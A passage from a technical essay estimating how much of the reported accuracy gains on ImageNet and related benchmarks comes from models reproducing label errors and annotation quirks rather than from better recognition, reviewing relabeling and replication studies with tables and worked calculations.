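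A model can gain those points just by having a low threshold for answering "yes", even if it has learned nothing about COCO's annotators. Further training can also change this threshold without changing the model's size. A version of InternVL2.5-26B with additional preference training answers "yes" to 58.3% of the questions and drops from 11th to last.

Some rankings are more stable than the overall one. Neuhaus and Hein report that the models stay in roughly the same order when ranked by precision or recall alone. In the hardest version of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, Ovis2-8B, Ovis2-4B and InternVL2.5-78B were already the top three under the original labels.

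### Relabeled chest X-rays

Medical images are useful for studying learned labeling errors because experts often revise labels that cheaper methods produced. For *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) assembled 26,600 chest X-rays with labels for signs of pneumonia. Software had extracted the original labels from radiologists' reports, and a later review supplied new ones. The original labels had a noise rate of 12.7%. An image model could learn these errors only if the wording that misled the software correlated with something visible in the X-ray.

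The study used the X-rays to compare methods for choosing which labels to recheck first. One method got 90% of the labels right with a third as many new annotations as random checking needed. All the methods used the same ResNet-50 encoder, so the experiment did not test the effect of model size.

However, the result clearly reversed on ordinary photographs in the same study. Bernhardt and colleagues introduced image-dependent errors into 40% of the CIFAR-10H labels, in both the training and validation data. They compared a network pretrained without labels to one trained by co-teaching, a method in which two networks select examples for each other whose labels are probably correct.

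| Training method | Noisy validation labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining without labels | 46.5% | 65.8% |
| Co-teaching | 45.9% | 69.9% |

The pretrained network matches slightly more of the noisy labels but considerably fewer of the correct ones, as expected if it had learned more of the errors. The two networks are the same size, so the change in their ranking between noisy and correct labels comes from the training method. However, the lead on noisy labels is only 0.6 points, and the noise is far heavier than in ImageNet.

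### A test set with a third of its labels wrong

ImageNet-Hard collects images from seven ImageNet-style datasets that CLIP, a model trained on images and text, misclassified in all 324 crops tried. Guo compared the images from ImageNet's validation set with the ReImageNet labels and found that 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers. Yet scoring models against ReImageNet's classes changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.2. No model in the top ten moved more than two places.

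Of these results, this one comes closest to an unchanged order, but it is a weak test for learned habits. An image entered the set only if CLIP never gave an accepted label, so the set leaves out any wrong label that CLIP reproduced. Guo shows how strong such filtering can be. Among ImageNet validation images that all 66 label-trained classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% overall. By these figures, about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels were not reproduced by any of the 66 classifiers. Correcting those labels cannot expose a learned habit in any of these models, whatever their size.

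## How much recorded progress was fit to the labels

A network's score on the original labels differs from its true accuracy in two ways. The network loses credit when it names a valid class other than the recorded one, and it gains credit when it repeats a recorded label that is wrong. As shares of all images,

score on original labels = valid answers − uncredited valid answers + false matches.

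Suppose a network gives valid answers on 90 of 100 images, but 8 of those answers differ from the original labels and get no credit. On 3 other images, it gets credit for a wrong answer because the label is wrong in the same way. It scores 90 − 8 + 3 = 85. A newer network that also gives 90 valid answers, with 5 uncredited and 4 wrong answers credited, scores 89. It gains four points without recognizing anything better. A third network with 95 valid answers, 12 of them uncredited, and 2 wrong answers credited scores 85, the same as the first network, even though it gives five more valid answers.

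Each available method measures a different part of this sum. Researchers can count false matches on images whose labels are known to be wrong. They can test networks on newly collected images to see whether the networks' gains depend on the particular validation images. Experts can review apparent mistakes to find valid answers that were marked wrong.

### Counting false matches

On the 1,428 images in the correctable set, NASNet-Large predicts the original label 280 times and ResNet-18 predicts it 93 times. The difference of 187 images is 0.37% of the validation set. NASNet-Large leads ResNet-18 by about 12.7 points on the full set, so the known false matches account for about 3% of its lead. The table repeats the calculation for other networks.

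| NASNet-Large compared with | Extra false matches | In points | Overall lead | Share of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 187 | 0.37 | 12.7 points | 2.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 87 | 0.17 | 6.4 points | 2.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 62 | 0.12 | 4.2 points | 3.0% |
| VGG-19, batch-normalized | 94 | 0.19 | 8.3 points | 2.3% |
| AlexNet | 122 | 0.24 | 26.0 points | 0.9% |

ResNet-18 is an outlier on the correctable set, but the estimate doesn't depend on ResNet-18, because the share is almost the same for ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. The overall leads come from a PyTorch copy of NASNet-Large and the false matches from a Keras copy, which may be slightly less accurate. Even if the Keras copy's lead over ResNet-18 were 12 points, the share would still be about 3%.

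Scoring both networks on the corrected labels would reduce NASNet-Large's lead by 417 images, or 0.83 points, rather than 187 images. The reduction is larger because ResNet-18 also gives the corrected label on 230 more images, for which it got no credit under the original labels. The 417 figure depends more on how the images were chosen, because it relies on labels that the flagging network proposed.

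### Errors that nobody flagged

The count of 187 is probably too low, because it covers only errors that Northcutt and colleagues' network flagged. The network was more likely to miss a wrong label that it had itself learned to predict, so the missed errors may include many of the false matches.

In the experts' sample of unflagged images, 3.2% had correctable errors, which implies about 1,430 more wrong labels. The sample contained only 32 such images, so the true number could plausibly be between 950 and 1,900. On the correctable set, NASNet-Large repeats 13.1 percentage points more of the wrong labels than ResNet-18 does. If the same gap holds for these additional labels, its extra false matches double to about 374, which is 0.75 percentage points, or 6% of its lead.

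A network can also gain accuracy by matching a wrong label when neither the original nor the proposed class is right. Workers found 293 such images among the flagged ones, and the experts' rate of 3.7% implies about 1,650 among the rest. With these included, there are about 4,800 wrong labels. The same 13.1-point difference would then produce about 630 extra false matches, or 1.3 points of accuracy. Using the roughly 6,000 wrong labels in ReImageNet would raise this to 1.6 points.

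ReImageNet's count may be too high. Annotators for *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a test set of images that belong to no ImageNet class, rechecked 2,597 images to which ReImageNet had assigned no class. They found that 962 (37%) did show an ImageNet class. ReImageNet's annotators had marked most of the 2,597 as uncertain, and some of the images' original labels may be right.

Applying the 13.1-point difference outside the correctable set is also a guess. The difference would be smaller if both networks repeat wrong labels that are easy mistakes to make, and larger if the labels depend on cues that only the stronger network detects.

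### New images from the same procedure

Researchers can also test recorded progress by collecting new images and checking whether newer networks still outperform older ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to find out whether years of tuning on the same validation images had inflated the scores. Their test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, ten per class.

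Recht and colleagues searched Flickr, one of ImageNet's sources, for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. At least ten Mechanical Turk workers then judged each candidate, using a close copy of the original task. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who accepted it as an example of its class. The researchers also measured selection frequencies for a sample of the original validation images, and chose new images to match the distribution of those frequencies in each class. Finally, they reviewed the new set by hand and removed images with incorrect labels.

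Every network they tested scored much lower on the new images, but the order hardly changed.

| Network | Original images | ImageNetV2 | Rank, original to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 to 3 |
| NASNet-Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 to 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 to 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 to 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 to 30 |
| VGG-19, batch-normalized | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 to 44 |
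| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 to 64 |

NASNet-Large, which falls to 29th of 34 networks on the corrected labels of the correctable set, ranks first here. Recht and colleagues fitted a line to all their networks:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points,

with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 1.19 for the slope. If researchers had raised scores by keeping designs that happened to suit the 50,000 validation images, later networks should have gained less on new ones. They gained slightly more.

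To explain the overall drop, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error into three parts. If S is the original test set, S′ the new one, D and D′ the populations they represent, and L the error rate, then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The first bracket is the effect of adapting to the original test images, the second is the difference between the two populations, and the third is sampling error in the new set, which is at most about one point. They attribute most of the drop to the difference between the populations, because the new images seem harder. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched set than on the original images, but 2.1 points higher on a set of the candidates that workers accepted most often.

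They acknowledge that their experiment cannot rule out every kind of adaptation. If tuning had inflated all the scores by about the same amount, the slope would not show it. But equal inflation would not explain why newer networks score higher than older ones, so it matters little for measuring progress.

### Correcting the difficulty of ImageNetV2

The new images were harder partly because of how Recht and colleagues matched them to the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compare the problem to matching coins in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). Suppose someone has a pile of coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins, flips each coin ten times, and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. The kept coins look like the ones that always land heads, but they will land heads only about half the time in the next ten flips.

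Selection frequency from ten workers is noisy in the same way. Most pictures in the Flickr pool matched their class less well than ImageNet's pictures, which had already passed a selection. A Flickr picture that 75% of workers accepted was therefore more likely to have scored too high by chance than an ImageNet picture with the same result. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that the matched set is a mixture of images as good as ImageNet's and images drawn from the unfiltered pool. With n workers per image, the unfiltered share is (α + β)/(n + α + β), where α and β describe the quality of the pool. If α and β are both 2 and n is 10, that share is 4/14, or 29%.

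They measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image. Recht and colleagues had measured averages of 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones, but the averages were now 85.2% and 80.7%. Correcting for this difference and for the remaining noise reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5.

The correction also lowered the slope in their analysis, from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so there is no longer good evidence that newer networks gain more on new images than on the original ones. The gains still carry over almost in full. If a share f of them had come from fitting particular validation images, and the sets were otherwise equally difficult, the slope would be about 1 − f. The lower end of the interval is 0.92, so f could be as high as about 8%.

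### Why a replication repeats the quirks

A slope near 1 is much weaker evidence that models haven't learned labeling habits, because those habits also raise accuracy on new images labeled in the same way. In Recht and colleagues' formula, such a habit is part of both D and D′, so it would not show up in any of the three bracketed terms.

In the whippet example, the network that uses the racetrack matched 78 of the 100 original labels, and the one that always answers "whippet" matched 70. If researchers collect another 100 whippets with the same searches and the same process for workers to accept them, the two networks will again score about 78% and 70%. The eight-point gain carries over, although the higher-scoring network identifies only 60% of the dogs correctly.

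Recht and colleagues removed wrong labels by hand, which makes ImageNetV2 an imperfect copy in this respect. With fewer wrong labels there are fewer opportunities for false matches, so a gain that depended heavily on them should have shrunk. But an effect of 3% or 6% of the gain would be within the uncertainty of the slope. The review also kept images whose labels were valid but depended on the search. For example, a soldier in a spiked helmet, found by searching for "pickelhaube", would keep that label in both sets.

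### Several valid labels on ImageNetV2

Anzaku and colleagues attribute much of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to images with several valid labels. When scored against a single label, their 315 networks were roughly 6 to 14 points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet images. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and it was less than one point for 78 networks. With a stricter score, which gives a network as many guesses as the image has labels and considers all of them, the drop was 0 to 6 points.

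Anzaku and colleagues conclude that ImageNetV2 contains many more images with several labels than the original set does, but the two sets of labels come from different procedures. They used ReaL for the original images, which gives several labels to about 16% of them and kept a single label on half of its images without review. The ImageNetV2 labels, from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), give several labels to about 48%. ReaL accepts about 1.2 answers per image on average, compared with at least 1.9 for the ImageNetV2 labels, so a network has more chances to be right on ImageNetV2.

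In 2020, Shankar and colleagues sampled 1,000 images from each set and estimated that 30.0% and 34.4% had several labels. Anzaku and colleagues note that it is unclear which version of ImageNetV2 that study used. Even so, much of the difference between 16% and 48% probably comes from the annotation. If so, the drop disappears partly because one set was scored more generously.

The study also compares accuracy on two sets of images, which does not test whether gains between networks carry over. It does show that many valid answers get no credit when each image has only one label, but expert reviews measure that more directly.

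### Experts review the remaining mistakes

For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar and colleagues collected the predictions of about 70 models on 20,000 validation images. Three experts decided whether each distinct prediction was valid. The team also had people classify 1,000 of the images, and five experts judged the answers of people and models together. The resulting score, multi-label accuracy, counts any valid class as correct. It is averaged over classes, so it is not exactly the share of images classified correctly.

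A list made by reviewing existing models' predictions can miss valid answers that only a later model gives. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens with a three-billion-parameter vision transformer. The model matched 89.5% of the original labels and had a multi-label accuracy of 96.3%. It made 676 apparent mistakes on Shankar and colleagues' images. For 221 of these, no earlier model had given the same answer, so nobody had reviewed it.

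Five reviewers judged all 221, discussed any disagreement and then voted. They confirmed that one plain yellow car was a taxi by identifying the city from a bridge in the background and looking up its taxis. They decided that in 140 cases the model was right or the recorded answer was wrong. A second round, covering the remaining 536 apparent mistakes, removed another 158 as correct, unclear or based on a faulty label. That left 378 mistakes and raised the model's multi-label accuracy to 97.9%.

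By this measure, the model was wrong about 2% of the time, compared with 10.5% under the original labels. Roughly four fifths of its recorded errors were therefore not clear errors of recognition. The comparison is approximate because the two scores cover different images and are averaged differently. The reviewers also looked only at answers marked wrong, so their review could raise the model's score but hardly lower it.

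Vasudevan and colleagues classed 40.7% of the remaining mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model labelled a tray of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. Most of the others involved confusion between similar classes. The averaged model of Wortsman and colleagues is more accurate on the original labels, and 35.7% of its remaining mistakes were major. A lower share would be expected if higher scores reflect better recognition, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

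### Did serious errors keep falling?

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, automated this kind of review so that they could apply it to 962 models. For each answer that differs from the original label, their program looks for the mildest explanation:

- The answer is valid, either because the classes overlap or because the image shows another listed object.
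- The answer is a close relative of a valid class, such as a cornet in place of a French horn. They grouped similar classes into 161 families to detect this.
- The image shows something outside ImageNet's list, and the model names a similar class.
- The object is an unusual example of its class, or the model names something that often appears with it.

The program counts any error left after these steps as a severe failure. Peychev and colleagues found that the share of severe failures among models' errors fell markedly as accuracy on the original labels rose. The total number of errors also fell, so the number of severe failures fell even faster than their share. The trend held across model designs, sizes and training data.

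This is strong evidence that recorded progress included real improvement. Learning which of several valid labels the dataset records would raise a model's original score, but it would not stop the model from mistaking dough for a puzzle. The automatic categories are cruder than expert judgment. Choosing the mildest explanation also keeps the count of severe failures low, but this rule applies to weak and strong models alike. Valid answers that no earlier model had given could still count as mistakes, which would make the strongest models look worse than they are.

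Models trained on more data also made less severe errors than other models with the same accuracy on the original labels. The original score therefore did not capture some differences in how well models recognized images.

### When the original labels hide progress

Marking valid answers wrong lowers a model's score, but it hides progress only if the number of these answers grows as models improve. Suppose 10% of a test's labels are random errors that no network matches. A network that improves from 70% to 80% on the true classes would then improve from 63% to 72% on the recorded labels, a gain of nine points instead of ten.

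Images with several objects can have the same effect. A weak network often recognizes none of the objects, while a better one recognizes them but may name one that the dataset didn't record. Peychev and colleagues found that the number of valid answers marked wrong for this reason rose with accuracy, then fell among the strongest models. In some models, missing labels accounted for up to 60% of the recorded errors.

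They attribute the later fall to models using labeling biases to choose the recorded answer, citing Tsipras and colleagues. Naming the most prominent object would also reduce these errors, and the study doesn't separate the two causes. The fall also has an arithmetic cause, because a model that matches 90% of the original labels can have at most 10% of its answers marked wrong, valid or not. Choosing models for high original accuracy therefore favors those with few valid answers marked wrong.

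The two biases have opposite effects, and their balance changed over time. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, accuracy rose slightly more on ReaL than on the original labels, as one would expect if uncredited answers were still increasing. From ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, it rose much less on ReaL than on the original labels.

Some abilities hardly affect the original score. Anzaku and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, placed between two and nine of them on a black background, and tested whether networks could name them all. They combined the objects at random, so a network could not use the things that usually appear with an object as a clue. VOLO-D5, trained with separate labels for different parts of each picture, ranked 56th of the 315 networks on the original labels but third on this test. CaiT-M48 rose from 81st to tenth. The pictures are artificial, but the result shows that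 single-label scores can miss a real difference in what networks recognize.

### Why the ReaL slope is not the fitted share

The slope of 0.51 for the stronger models in Beyer and colleagues' study might suggest that 49% of their gain came from fitting the labels. Rearranging the formula at the start of this section shows what the remaining 49% contains, if ReaL is accurate and covers the same images:

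1 − slope = (rise in false matches − rise in uncredited valid answers) / gain in original score.

A drop in uncredited answers lowers the slope, whatever the cause. Suppose 20 of 100 images show two objects, and the original label is the main object in 14 of them. A network that recognizes both objects and picks one at random matches 10 of these 20 labels on average, while one that always picks the main object matches 14. The second network scores four points higher on the original labels and the same on ReaL. But most people would also pick the main object, so the higher score need not come from fitting an annotation quirk.

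The slope without any fitting need not be 1 either. In the example with 10% random label errors, ten points of real progress produce nine points of recorded progress, a slope of 1.11. Some fitting could therefore be present even at a slope of 1, because the points gained by fitting would offset those lost to bad labels. ReaL's missing labels and inherited quirks distort the slope further, in opposite directions. The slope can show that the relation between the two scores changed, but it can't be converted into the percentage of recorded progress that came from fitting without further assumptions.

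### A range for one step

Comparing ResNet-18 with NASNet-Large allows a rough estimate that includes both false matches and better guessing of the recorded label. To estimate the effect of guessing, suppose that both networks recognize objects as well in images with several objects as in other images, but score ten points lower on them, roughly the drop in Tsipras and colleagues' study. On these images, 86% of ResNet-18's valid answers then match the original label, compared with 88% of NASNet-Large's. Since a fifth of images have several objects, this difference adds about 0.4 points to NASNet-Large's overall lead. If NASNet-Large's accuracy fell by only eight points on these images, guessing would add 0.8 points.

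| Estimate | Wrong labels included | From false matches | From guessing | Total | Share of 12.7-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The 1,428 in the correctable set | 0.37 points | None | 0.4 points | 3% |
| Middle | About 2,850, with those the experts' sample implies | 0.75 points | 0.4 points | 1.1 points | 9% |
| High | About 6,000, from ReImageNet | 1.6 points | 0.8 points | 2.4 points | 19% |

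All three estimates assume that NASNet-Large repeats 13.1 percentage points more of the wrong labels than ResNet-18. If the difference were twice as large across ReImageNet's wrong labels, the high estimate would rise to about 4 points, or nearly a third of the lead. The estimates may instead be too high. They count every extra false match as fitting, including ordinary mistakes that a person might make, and every improvement in guessing as a learned habit, including better recognition of which object is prominent.

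Fitting to the labels probably accounted for a larger share of later gains, when models had begun to give fewer valid answers that the original labels did not credit. From ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, accuracy rose by 12.3 points on the original labels and 7.6 on ReaL. If the whole 4.7-point difference came from fitting, it accounted for 38% of the gain on the original labels. This estimate assumes that ReaL is accurate, that prominence plays no part, and that accuracy would rise equally on both sets of labels without fitting. Among the four strong supervised models scored on ReImageNet, accuracy on the new labels rises by about 0.77 points for each point gained on the original labels, so the same reasoning gives 23%.
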